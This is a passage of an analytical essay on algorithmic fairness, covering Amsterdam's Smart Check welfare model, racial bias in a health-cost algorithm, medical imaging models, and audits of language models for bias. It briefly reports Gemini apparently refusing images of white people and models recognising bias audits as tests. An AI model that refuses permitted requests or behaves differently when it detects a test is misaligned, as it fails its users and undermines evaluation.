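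Defenders reply that every threshold already implies how much weight one harm gets against another. A court that detains people above a risk of 25% is willing to detain four people to prevent one crime, even if it doesn't say so. Choosing a fairness measure also means deciding which mistakes matter, as Amsterdam had to do for its welfare checks. Stating the weights at least lets people argue about them, and a rough figure is often enough. The hospital doesn't need to know exactly how much extra weight Group 2 deserves, only whether it is more or less than 1.8.

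This reply is convincing, but it doesn't settle who should decide how much a missed cancer matters. If the people who pay for scans decide this, the formula will make their preferences look neutral.

### Burdens that a total can hide

A low total can hide a heavy burden on a small group. Suppose Group 1 now has 9,000 patients and Group 2 has 1,000. Model D misses 20 patients per 1,000 in Group 1 and 70 per 1,000 in Group 2, or 250 in all. A new model that missed 18 and 85 per 1,000 would miss 247 in all, three fewer than Model D, but it would miss 15 more in Group 2, which was already worse off.

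Minimax fairness has the opposite problem. It would prefer a model that missed 69 patients per 1,000 in both groups to Model D, even though that model would catch only one more patient in Group 2 and miss 441 more in Group 1. A limit of 75 misses per 1,000 in each group avoids both problems. It excludes the model that misses 85 per 1,000 in Group 2, and Model D has the lower total of the remaining two. So the best form of the view is probably to minimize total misses while keeping each group under a limit, though people would also have to agree on the limit.

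Harms that nobody records are harder to deal with. Corbett-Davies and colleagues call their measure "immediate utility" because it leaves out the long-term effects of a policy, such as what high detention rates do to a neighbourhood. A hospital's count of harms also depends on its records. Suppose doctors never diagnosed another 30 cases in Group 2, and Model D misses all of them while Model C finds them. With groups of 1,000 each, D's true total is 120 and C's is still 98, so a hospital relying on its records would choose the wrong model.

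Switching to equal error rates would not help, because error rates depend on the same records. Mittelstadt and colleagues themselves say equal selection rates are suitable when past data probably reflect prejudice and there is no agreed way to check who really has the outcome.

### Whether equality matters when it reduces no harm

Some people think unequal treatment is wrong even when ending it would not reduce anyone's suffering. If a government wrongly struck 3% of one religion's members off the voting register and 1% of everyone else, members of that religion could complain not only that some of them had lost their votes, but also that the state had taken less care over their rights than over other people's.

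Mittelstadt and colleagues agree that stigma and unequal concern are real harms, but they deny that levelling down repairs them. Striking off 3% of everyone would show no more respect for the first group, whose members would still lose as many votes. Hertweck and colleagues add that it seems unreasonable to impose a form of fairness that leaves every group worse off, especially if the groups reject it.

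There are exceptions. When opponents sued to stop Benton County, Oregon, from giving marriage licences to same-sex couples, the county stopped issuing licences to anyone until the courts had ruled on the state's marriage law. Supporters of same-sex marriage saw this as a temporary step that treated all couples as equals and put pressure on the state. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that developers could similarly hold back a model's performance for the best-served group until it works acceptably for everyone. This would be risky in a hospital, where patients could die in the meantime.

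Most philosophers who value equality also value welfare, so they can call B better than the other models in one respect and still reject it. They may reasonably prefer C to D, even though C misses eight more diagnoses. But to prefer B to C, they would have to accept 62 more missed diagnoses, 20 of them in the group that equality was meant to help.

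## Whether to correct a biased system or abandon it

Every response so far assumes that institutions will keep scoring people and should do so as fairly, or as harmlessly, as they can. Some researchers and campaigners think that certain institutions should stop. They think the problem is what these institutions use models to predict and how they then treat the people the models flag, and that adjusting the models would change neither.

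### The case for abandonment

A pretrial risk tool that never made a mistake would have calibrated scores and equal error rates, because perfect prediction is one of the exceptions to the impossibility theorems. With the base rates in ProPublica's counts, a court that detained everyone the tool flagged would jail 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants. Green (2021) argues in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* that this would still be unjust, because past and present discrimination has put Black Americans at higher risk of committing crimes. The court would be punishing Black communities for their disadvantage, and the tool's perfect record would make this look fair.

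Green traces the problem to two places outside the model. Unequal conditions give the groups different base rates, and the court then locks up people with high scores. Governments can change both. Better access to education, welfare and housing reduces crime, so it could narrow the gap in risk. Several places in the US have stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies without seeing more reoffending, and some programmes offer high-risk defendants support instead of jail.

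Green calls this an escape from the impossibility of fairness. The mathematical conflict remains unless the base rates become equal, but it matters less once people no longer lose their freedom because of a high score.

Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) calls for a ban on risk profiling in law enforcement, social security and migration. It defines risk profiling as estimating how likely people are to break a law or rule. Drawing on 133 academic publications, it argues that developers have no reliable record of who commits crime or fraud, so they use stand-ins such as rearrests or honest mistakes on benefit forms. It also argues that being selected is itself a harm, because officials treat someone as a suspect for resembling past offenders.

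The choice of whom to check also affects the next set of records. When officials check one group more often, they find more offenders in it, just as heavier policing produces more arrests. A model trained on these records will rate the group as riskier, and officials will check it even more.

According to Amnesty International, a caseworker who reviews each flag can't undo this, because the unequal treatment began when the system selected the person. In its shorter statement, *Risk profiling systems used to identify potential offenders* (2026), the organisation therefore wants the ban to apply even when humans make the final decision, and to cover simple rules as well as machine learning. In *Open Kaart Overheid* (2026), the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom also wants the government to stop using discriminatory algorithms, and asks people harmed by them to describe their experiences.

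Other critics would abandon some systems and keep others. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, see a warning sign when ethnic origin influences nearly every fact in the data, because an algorithm would then "paper over a system that needs fundamental change". Hilde Weerts, who studied fairness methods for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* (April 2026) that these methods can measure a gap but can't determine whether there is a good reason for it. There are also countless ways to make a model select equal numbers of men and women, and many have nothing to do with why anyone wanted equality. Weerts thinks the only way to prevent discrimination is to deal with its deeper causes, but agrees only partly with Amnesty International. Weerts says some systems could work if officials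 built them properly, though the cost might make it better to prevent fraud instead.

Amnesty International goes too far in saying that officials should presume a correlation is spurious unless they have rigorously ruled this out. A pattern that keeps holding in new cases is useful for prediction even if nobody knows its cause. Amnesty's argument is much stronger on the moral question of whether such a pattern justifies treating someone as a suspect. Its claim that technical corrections don't work can be checked against the recorded results of past attempts.

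### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

Amsterdam's attempt to correct a welfare model is unusually well documented. The city knew the dangers because an algorithm had played a part in a national scandal over child care benefits. Officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Amsterdam's caseworkers read each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. By the city's figures, more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Officials hoped that a model called Smart Check would select fewer people for investigation and be right more often. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), they expected it to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out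 of debt collection.

Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant, including their assets, their earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. It did not use gender, nationality, age or obvious stand-ins for them, such as postcodes. The city chose a type of model whose workings people can follow, and sent applications with a risk score above 0.56 for investigation.

The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, using the label "investigation-worthy", which is a judgment by city staff, not a record of fraud. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city admitted that this label was open to subjective interpretation. The records also covered only people officials had already decided to investigate. More than half had the label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the city's welfare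 recipients.

The Participation Council, which represents benefit recipients and their advocates, objected from the start. Its criticism led the city to drop some variables, including age, but in March 2022 the council asked officials to end the experiment. It argued that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports similar distrust among benefit recipients more widely. With a hypothetical right of appeal, they trusted AI in welfare decisions only slightly more and still rejected its use.

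### What the city's figures show

The city judged the model's fairness by comparing the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged. This measure, the false positive share, belongs to none of the three main families. Officials chose it because a needless investigation harms the person investigated, and they wanted that burden to fall equally on every group. They rejected the false discovery rate, which is the share of flags that are wrong (100% minus the positive predictive value), because they thought it mainly measured the model's efficiency.

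Lighthouse Reports obtained these figures for the original model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate (wrong flags among all flags) | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share (wrong flags among all applicants) | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate (wrong flags among people who needed no investigation) | 25.86% | 43.88% |

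Wrongly flagged applicants make up 13.70% of all Dutch applicants and 25.86% of those who needed no investigation. So 53% of Dutch applicants (13.70 / 25.86) needed no investigation and 47% did, which is the base rate. Among non-Dutch applicants, 40% (17.68 / 43.88) needed no investigation, so the base rate is 60%.

Measures of fairness conflict here as they did in the COMPAS dispute. Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, those who were not Dutch were much more likely to be flagged, yet flags were more often correct for non-Dutch applicants than for Dutch ones. Someone using Northpointe's argument could even say that the model was harsher on the Dutch.

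The city's measure doesn't resolve this. If the system wrongly flagged 14% of each group, each community as a whole would bear the same burden, which the city could cite in its defense. But the false positive rates would be 14 / 53, or 26%, for Dutch applicants and 14 / 40, or 35%, for non-Dutch ones, so an innocent non-Dutch applicant would still be about a third more likely to face an investigation.

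Base rates of 47% and 60% are also far too high for ordinary applicants. They look like the rates in the training records, so we can't tell from them whether non-Dutch applicants in general made more mistakes. They may only reflect whom caseworkers chose to investigate and how they judged what they found.

Such unusual records also make a threshold hard to choose. Suppose 70 of 1,000 ordinary applicants need investigation, and the model's error rates are the same as for Dutch applicants in the table. It would find 31 of the 70 and wrongly flag 240 of the other 930, so nearly nine in ten flags would be wrong. The real result would probably be better, because most ordinary applicants look less suspicious than people officials have already investigated. But a threshold that seems sensible when half the records have the label can be much too low when few applicants do.

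### The correction and the pilot

The city first tested the model on recent applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women.

The developers responded by reweighting the training data, making some records count for more than others. Suppose there are 1,000 Western and 1,000 non-Western records, and 470 of the Western records and 600 of the non-Western records have the label. If each labelled Western record counts as 1.14 records and each labelled non-Western record as 0.89, each group has about 535 labelled records after weighting. The developers adjusted the weights of the unlabelled records in the opposite direction. The model then learns as if both groups needed investigation equally often.

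This repair is reasonable if caseworkers had labelled non-Western applicants unfairly, but the city didn't know whether they had. When it checked their decisions, it found that the caseworkers had wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often, so prejudice against migrants in the old decisions was not an obvious explanation for the model's bias.

On past data, the reweighting gave the two nationality groups almost equal false positive shares, and internal tests suggested the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. In its *Researchworthiness* entry in the national Algorithm Register, the city said the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

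The digital-rights campaigner Hans de Zwart, who had been advising the city informally, warned that reweighting by nationality could still leave migrant women worse off, or migrant women in particular postcodes. Lighthouse Reports later found a related problem with full-time parents, a group the city hadn't checked. The model had already wrongly flagged them more often than other people, and the reweighting widened that gap.

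In 2023 the city used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications, and most of the biases reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also sent more people for investigation than before, though it was meant to send fewer, and its flags were hardly more reliable than the caseworkers'.

Some of the gap between women and men could have been chance. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, it wrongly flagged 12.2% of the women. Two groups of 800 would differ by at least that much about 16% of the time even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag members of both. Chance is a less convincing explanation for a reversal across most of the groups tested. Either way, the pilot gave the city no evidence that its correction had worked.

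The sources give different dates for the pilot. The Algorithm Register gives April to July 2023, Lighthouse Reports gives June to August, and the Pulitzer Center says the city had planned to start in March. The last two both say the city announced the end of the pilot in late November 2023, but Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says officials didn't shelve the whole project until autumn 2024.

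A more important disagreement is over how Smart Check was compared with caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center says a human reviewed the same applications as the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two directly. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the finding that Smart Check did no better than caseworkers relies on the caseworkers' results from before the pilot.

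### Whether reducing one bias always increases another

The city's own figures show that reducing bias by one definition doesn't always increase it by another, although Lighthouse Reports compares the city's problem to a game of whack-a-mole in which it always does. The reweighting did have this effect, narrowing the gap in false positive rates and widening the gap in false discovery rates.

Suppose officials had ignored one in ten flags for non-Dutch applicants, chosen at random. The share flagged would fall from 53.0% to 47.7%, and the false positive rate from 43.9% to 39.5%, so both would be closer to the Dutch figures. The false discovery rate would stay at 33.3%, because a random tenth of the flags contains a tenth of the wrong ones. The gap in missed cases would also shrink, from about 15 percentage points to 9, and none of the gaps would grow.

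This would be a poor policy, because it narrows the last gap by missing more non-Dutch applications that need attention. A more accurate model could do better, since greater accuracy reduces the net unfairness in Elzayn and Goldin's identity. The theorems show only that an imperfect model can't close every gap completely when base rates differ. Amsterdam's pilot was far from that limit, so the theorems don't explain why it failed.

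### What remained after the model

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot because of the bias. The project manager, Paul de Koning, had wanted another year to improve the model. By then the city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

Applications went back to the caseworkers, whose decisions the city had already found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that by stopping the model, the city was also choosing to accept that bias. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council had a good answer. The council had always said the existing process was discriminatory too, and it wanted the city to deal with living costs, paperwork and the city's distrust of recipients.

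Berkers and Van der Vliet are both right, because they are talking about different things. Berkers compares a model with caseworkers doing the same job, and the evidence does not strongly favour either. Van der Vliet objects to the job itself. Green likewise rejects a choice between a flawed algorithm and an equally flawed status quo, and suggests reforming the policy that both serve.

Bias can also enter after people are selected for checks. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that an internal analysis at the UWV, the national benefits agency, found that the agency's fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly. Dropping a screening model would not by itself make such fines fairer.

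Ending selection altogether also has a drawback. Suppose 300 of 10,000 applications contain a serious problem, and a city has enough investigators to check 700. If it picks the 700 at random, every group faces the same chance of a check, but about 679 of the investigations will be needless. If caseworkers chose the 700 and were wrong slightly more than half the time, fewer than 400 would be needless. Amnesty International's definition of risk profiling suggests a third option, because it doesn't cover checks based on a person's own conduct that points to fraud. A city could investigate fewer people and require such evidence, though it would then miss some fraud.

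De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. The Dutch office that pays child care benefits has tried something similar since 2022. It uses a model to identify parents who may later have to repay large sums, and offers them a personal adviser. By June 2024 more than 1,800 parents had accepted help, most of them identified by the model. Green recommends this kind of change, in which a high score leads to support.

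There is still reason for suspicion. Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reports that the Netherlands Court of Audit found serious flaws in the system in 2025. Staff who look for abuse could read the advisers' notes, so a parent who asked for help might be giving evidence to a fraud investigator. Whether a flag is harmless therefore depends on the rules about who may use the information. In December 2026 the office was still using the model and hadn't entered it in the public register.

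### A health-care model with the wrong label

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found a large racial bias in a commercial health care tool, identified its cause and greatly reduced it. US hospitals use the tool to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the US each year.

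The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider anyone else above the 55th percentile. The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients. At the top-3% cut-off, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be considerably sicker to get the same score.

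The developers had used future medical costs as the label, assuming that sicker patients cost more. But the US spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, because Black patients have less access to care. Suppose each chronic illness leads to $2,000 of spending on a white patient and $1,600 on a Black patient. A white patient with four illnesses and a Black patient with five would both cost $8,000. A model that predicted costs perfectly would give them the same score.

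An auditor who checked calibration against costs would have found little wrong, even though cost was a poor stand-in for need. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* points out that cost would also have passed standard validity checks as a reliable measure.

To estimate how the bias affected patients, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a different selection, replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The share of Black patients among those selected automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase shows how much the bias mattered, but it comes from a simulation, not from a working model with a new label.

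Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the researchers trained a model to predict costs, and 26.7% when they trained one to predict the number of active chronic illnesses. The tool's maker then repeated the main analysis on a national dataset of about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias: Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. A new score that combined predicted health with predicted costs reduced this gap by 84%.

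That is much better evidence than a successful test at one hospital, but it comes from past records and doesn't show how many more Black patients later received care or became healthier. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that the original findings came from one algorithm at one medical centre, so other hospitals may have a different problem.

The number of chronic illnesses is also an imperfect label. Someone who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed diabetes, so the count probably still understates need among people with poor access to care. Obermeyer and colleagues partly dealt with this by also looking at test results such as blood sugar and blood pressure.

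Later researchers have looked for ways to detect such problems sooner. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compares total costs, avoidable costs and chronic illnesses as possible labels, and reports that 1,024 patients were enough to identify the least biased label. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* shows that the choice of inputs matters too. Suppose patients who live far from a hospital are slightly sicker but cost less because they visit less often. Including distance would improve predictions of cost but make the model worse at finding the patients who need care. A developer who has no better label can sometimes reduce the harm by leaving out such inputs.

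### Corrections that fail at a new hospital

Medical imaging offers a harder test, because researchers can try the same model on patients from other hospitals. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston to detect three conditions or identify X-rays that showed no disease. They compared errors that could delay treatment, such as missing a disease or declaring an ill patient healthy.

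The ordinary models had large gaps, up to 30 percentage points between age groups. Models that contained more information about patients' age, race and sex tended to have larger gaps. This suggests that the models used group membership as a shortcut, but doesn't prove it, because a model can contain information without using it.

Several correction methods worked well on new X-rays from the same source. Ordinary models missed an enlarged heart about 20 percentage points more often in one age group than in another. Corrected models could close this gap and still rank patients almost as accurately. But when the researchers made models fairer at judging that an X-ray showed no disease, calibration became less equal between groups, as expected from the theorems.

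Yang and colleagues then tried the models on X-rays from other places. Models that were more accurate in Boston were usually more accurate elsewhere, but models that were fairer in Boston were not reliably fairer elsewhere. In 5 of 16 combinations of task and patient characteristic, they tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in another 3 they tended only weakly to be fairer.

One model, trained on X-rays from Stanford, wrongly classified ill women and ill men as healthy at almost the same rate there. On the Boston X-rays, this error rate was 3.9 percentage points higher for women and 0.8 points higher for men than at Stanford, which left the women's rate 3.2 points above the men's. An audit at Stanford would not have revealed this gap.

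The models that stayed fairest in new places were often those that contained the least information about patients' groups. Yang and colleagues suggest that developers choose such models. *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (2023) warns against making this a requirement. Forcing a model to remove the information is likely to make it less accurate for everyone, and doesn't guarantee that similar patients get similar treatment. Developers can follow both papers' advice if they choose, from among accurate models, those that contain the least group information, without trying to remove all of it. Parikh and colleagues' mixed test results support this caution.

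### Why some corrections last

A correction that works in one place can fail in another because it is the wrong size. Suppose a model misses a disease in 20% of affected women and 10% of affected men at one hospital, and the developer closes the gap by adjusting the model to lower the rate for women by 10 percentage points. At a second hospital, the original model would have missed 12% of women and 10% of men. The same adjustment leaves it missing 2% of women and 10% of men, so a 2-point gap against women becomes an 8-point gap against men.

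Something similar may have happened in Amsterdam. The developers chose weights that removed a gap in old records, but the people in the pilot were different. Lighthouse Reports found the reversed bias hard to explain, so this is only a possibility. It would explain how a correction could work well in testing and then disadvantage the opposite group, even if nobody made a mistake in the calculations.

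In the health-care case, Obermeyer and colleagues knew why the scores were biased, and they changed what the model predicted instead of adding an offset to its results. A model that predicts illness doesn't depend on Black patients' costs being lower by the same amount at every hospital. The researchers could also check their work against diagnoses and laboratory tests, which were independent of the biased label. The city had only its own staff's opinions of who was worth investigating, so it could make the model's errors more equal by that standard without learning whether the standard was fair.

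A few cases can't establish a general rule, and this comparison is slightly uneven because Smart Check's correction had to work on live applications, while the published gain from the new health label was measured on records. Still, the relabelled score has passed a test on national data, and there is a good explanation of why it should work elsewhere. The reweighted welfare model had neither such a test nor such an explanation to support it when the city began its pilot.

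Amsterdam could have tried to get better evidence by investigating a random sample of applicants. That would have shown how common problems were among ordinary applicants and made it easier to set the threshold. But the same investigators would still have decided what counted as a problem, and innocent people in the sample would have had to go through an investigation. Amnesty International also rejects random samples as a basis for risk profiles.

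The case for abandoning a system like Smart Check is therefore strong. The city had no independent way to check its label, a flag could lead investigators to visit someone's home, and the model had shown no clear advantage over caseworkers. Abandoning the health-care tool, by contrast, could leave hospitals choosing patients with no better way to tell who is sickest, while changing its label directs more care to people who had been missing out. In medical imaging, it is usually sensible to keep a useful model but test it on each hospital's own patients before relying on it, and again when the patients or equipment change.

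## Whether a general-purpose language model can be fair in every setting

Nobody can test a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, in every use. The same model may screen job applications, suggest salaries, answer medical questions and write bedtime stories for people all over the world. A hospital can test an X-ray model on its own patients before relying on it, and a bank can compare groups because it knows who applied for its loans and later learns which borrowers repaid. But a false positive rate can't be calculated for bedtime stories, and no obvious sample of people represents everyone who might ask for one.

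Even when a language model makes yes-or-no decisions, a good result in one population may not carry over to another. Suppose a model approves every loan applicant who earns more than $40,000. At one branch, half of the applicants in each group earn that much, so the selection rates are equal. At another branch, 60% of one group and 30% of the other do, so the same rule produces a gap of 30 percentage points.

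Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) proved in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that no useful rule avoids this problem. Any rule that accepts some people and rejects others must accept someone in one group and reject someone in the other, because if it accepts one member of a group and rejects a second, everyone in the other group gets a different answer from one of those two. In a population where everyone in one group has the accepted person's records and everyone in the other has the rejected person's, the rule accepts all of one group and none of the other. So only a rule that gives everyone the same answer has equal selection rates in every population.

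They proved a similar result for equal error rates when the population stays the same but the task changes. Suppose a bank and an employer have the same facts about the same people, and these facts perfectly predict both loan repayment and job performance. Someone could use a rule that predicts repayment to choose employees. If 80% of the good workers in one group would repay a loan but only 50% in the other, this rule would wrongly reject 20% of the good workers in the first group and 50% in the second. Except in trivial cases, nobody can prepare data in advance that allows accurate predictions for both tasks and keeps error rates equal for every rule built on it.

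### The case that a fair language model is impossible

*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that a general-purpose language model can't be fair even by a single rigorous measure. It examines the main fairness frameworks that researchers developed for narrower systems.

| Framework | What it requires | Problem for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Unawareness | The model does not use sensitive facts such as sex | Text reveals these facts constantly, often indirectly |
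| Group fairness | Equal selection rates, equal error rates or calibration | No single population or outcome to measure |
| Individual fairness | Similar people get similar outputs | No definition of "similar" suits every use |
| Counterfactual fairness | A person would get the same output if they belonged to another group | Nobody knows what else would be different about the person in every setting |
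| Fair representations | The model's internal data keep useful information but not group membership | Some uses need information that others should ignore |
| Producer-side fairness | People who supply content get a fair share of attention | The model can use their content without sending them any readers |

Removing sensitive facts from text can also remove its meaning. In one paper's example, Alice has an easy time on a trip to South America because she grew up in Portugal. If the country is deleted, readers can't infer that she probably went to Brazil and spoke the language. Whether to ignore a person's sex also depends on the setting, since a doctor often needs to consider it but a lender usually shouldn't.

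Fairness to producers, such as shops and websites, is a newer problem. An auditor can check whether a model recommends different shops fairly when someone asks for coffee shops in San Francisco. But if someone asks how to roast coffee beans, the model may answer from several websites without sending visitors to any of them, so the sites get equal traffic only because they all get none.

Developers also combine models, and systems that are fair separately can be unfair together. Suppose applicants must pass two tools, one that screens applications and one that scores interviews, and each alone would pass half the men and half the women. If the same men pass both tools, but most women who pass one fail the other, half of the men get through and perhaps only 10% of the women.

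Lechner and colleagues prove their theorems, and the arithmetic of combining two tools needs no further assumptions. But Anthis and colleagues say they did not develop their claims mathematically, and much of their argument is a judgment about what is practical. Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 groups, and checking each group for 100 uses in 50 countries would mean more than five million results. That is far too many for a team of auditors but not mathematically impossible, whereas an imperfect score cannot both be calibrated and have equal error rates.

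*Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (2021) supports their point about choosing groups with a proof about programs that reconstruct a picture from incomplete data, such as a face from a blurred photo. Its fairness measure requires the program to keep faces in their original group equally often for every group. Suppose the program does this for 80% of the faces in each of three groups, white, South Asian and East Asian, but turns 10% of the faces in each Asian group into faces from the other. If an auditor then treats Asian people as one group, 90% of Asian faces stay Asian, while only 80% of white faces stay white. A program that sometimes confuses the two Asian groups can't satisfy the measure for both ways of dividing people, so its developer has to choose the groups first.

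Judgments about practicality can also go out of date. Anthis and colleagues thought that developers had no method precise enough to change how a model used a sensitive attribute in one task without affecting others. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) made some progress towards this in hiring. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, and simple anti-bias instructions did not remove the gaps. The researchers then found and neutralised the patterns inside the models that corresponded to race and gender, which reduced the gaps to less than 2.5% in every test. An employer could use this method to screen applicants, but it would be a bad idea to use it when a patient asks about a drug that affects women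 and men differently.

"Impossible" is therefore too strong if it means that no use of a language model can be fair. Lechner and colleagues rule out a guarantee given in advance, without knowledge of the population, but an employer knows who has applied and can measure the results. Anthis and colleagues themselves recommend testing models in particular uses, with the people affected, and want developers to publish information about how people use their products. They suggest that AI systems could help run many more tests than people can, but warn that these systems may have the same blind spots as the models they check.

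### When groups should be treated differently

In February 2024, Google's Gemini applied a reasonable rule in the wrong setting. Gizmodo (2024) reported that it had produced pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and had apparently refused to make images of white people. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), a Google executive announced that the company had paused the generation of images of people, three weeks after launching the feature. According to Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity*, Google had tried to make Gemini show a wide range of people but "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Showing a range makes sense when someone asks for pictures of doctors, but is historically false when they ask for German soldiers in 1943.

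Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, tested whether models can tell such cases apart. They reviewed 37 earlier sets of fairness tests for language models and found that 32 rewarded treating all groups alike. Their own eight sets each contain 2,000 multiple-choice questions, half of which call for treating groups differently and half for treating them the same. Four sets are about facts, such as US law or which religious groups face persecution, and four are about values, such as which insult is more harmful.

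One question describes a costume contest with a cash prize and asks whether a Lakota tribal member, a white American, or neither should avoid wearing a war bonnet. The expected answer is the white American, because the headdress has a special meaning in Lakota culture. The paired question replaces the war bonnet with a tiara, and the expected answer is neither.

The researchers calculated two scores. Difference awareness is the share of questions calling for different treatment on which the model picks the right group. Contextual awareness falls when the model also singles out a group on questions that call for equal treatment. If a model correctly picks a group on 600 of the 1,000 "different" questions and wrongly picks one on 200 of the "same" questions, its scores are

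$$\text{difference awareness} = \frac{600}{1000} = 0.6, \qquad \text{contextual awareness} = \frac{600}{600+200} = 0.75.$$

A model that singled out the right group on every "different" question but also singled out someone on every "same" question would score 1 on difference awareness and only 0.5 on contextual awareness.

Wang and colleagues tested ten models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 families in late 2024. GPT-4o and the smaller Gemma 2 model scored nearly perfectly on popular fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness.

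Common debiasing instructions usually made difference awareness worse. The researchers tested four such instructions on three of the larger models, including an instruction to answer without bias or stereotypes. Scores fell in nearly every case, especially on questions about values. Some factual answers also became wrong. A model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation might then say that neither sex was. The main exception was questions about asylum, perhaps because the instruction made models less likely to deny that either group had a case. Instructions to pay more attention to group differences led models to single out groups on "same" questions too.

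The questions about values are less authoritative than those about facts. In one set, the answers scored as correct support greater efforts to recruit Black Americans into well-paid occupations where they are underrepresented. A model that answers as an opponent of such efforts would gets a low score, even if it interprets the situation correctly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people may hold other values, and let users choose the sets that suit their purpose. The set on cultural appropriation also contains only 67 scenarios of each kind, which the researchers reworded many times.

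Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suggest that models can often recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is easier. They had ten models, including the recent GPT-5.6 Luna, decide whether a situation called for different treatment before answering the question. On the four test sets about values, this method gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test, even when compared with a method that showed the model worked examples from the same test. This is more promising than telling a model to be unbiased, because it separates two questions that the usual instruction combines. But it isn't reliable yet, since the final answer did not always improve even when the researchers supplied the correct first answer.

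### What audits of current models find

Most audits of language models change only a person's apparent race or sex and compare the answers. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of candidates who were identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically white name. They asked each model whether to call the candidate for a phone screen.

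| OpenAI model | Released | Race gap in callbacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | May 2023 | 2.12 points in favour of white names |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 0.61 points in favour of Black names |
| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | No significant gap |

GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap was larger than the 1.6 points that researchers had found among human recruiters at large US companies. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names, and nine favoured Black names, by up to 3 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men, while ten of the twelve newer models tested for sex bias favoured women. So in many models the bias first changed direction rather than simply shrinking. However, the evidence about earlier models is thin, because GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only one from 2023.

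Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found little demographic bias in five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They made 40,726 requests for ratings, decisions or rankings in hiring, lending and emergency care. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after they allowed for the number of tests. The order of the candidates seemed to matter at least as much as race, with those listed first gaining about a tenth of a place. For rankings in lending and emergency care, though, the study was too imprecise to rule out a penalty as small as one reported in an earlier study.

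The usual method of auditing, which shows a model the same application under several names, can't reveal a hidden preference for some names over others. In tests with four names, models ranked all the applications equally every time. When asked later what the request was for, they usually described it as a test of fairness or bias. They also gave equal ranks when the applications differed only in a hobby, so the ties don't prove that the models were hiding a preference.

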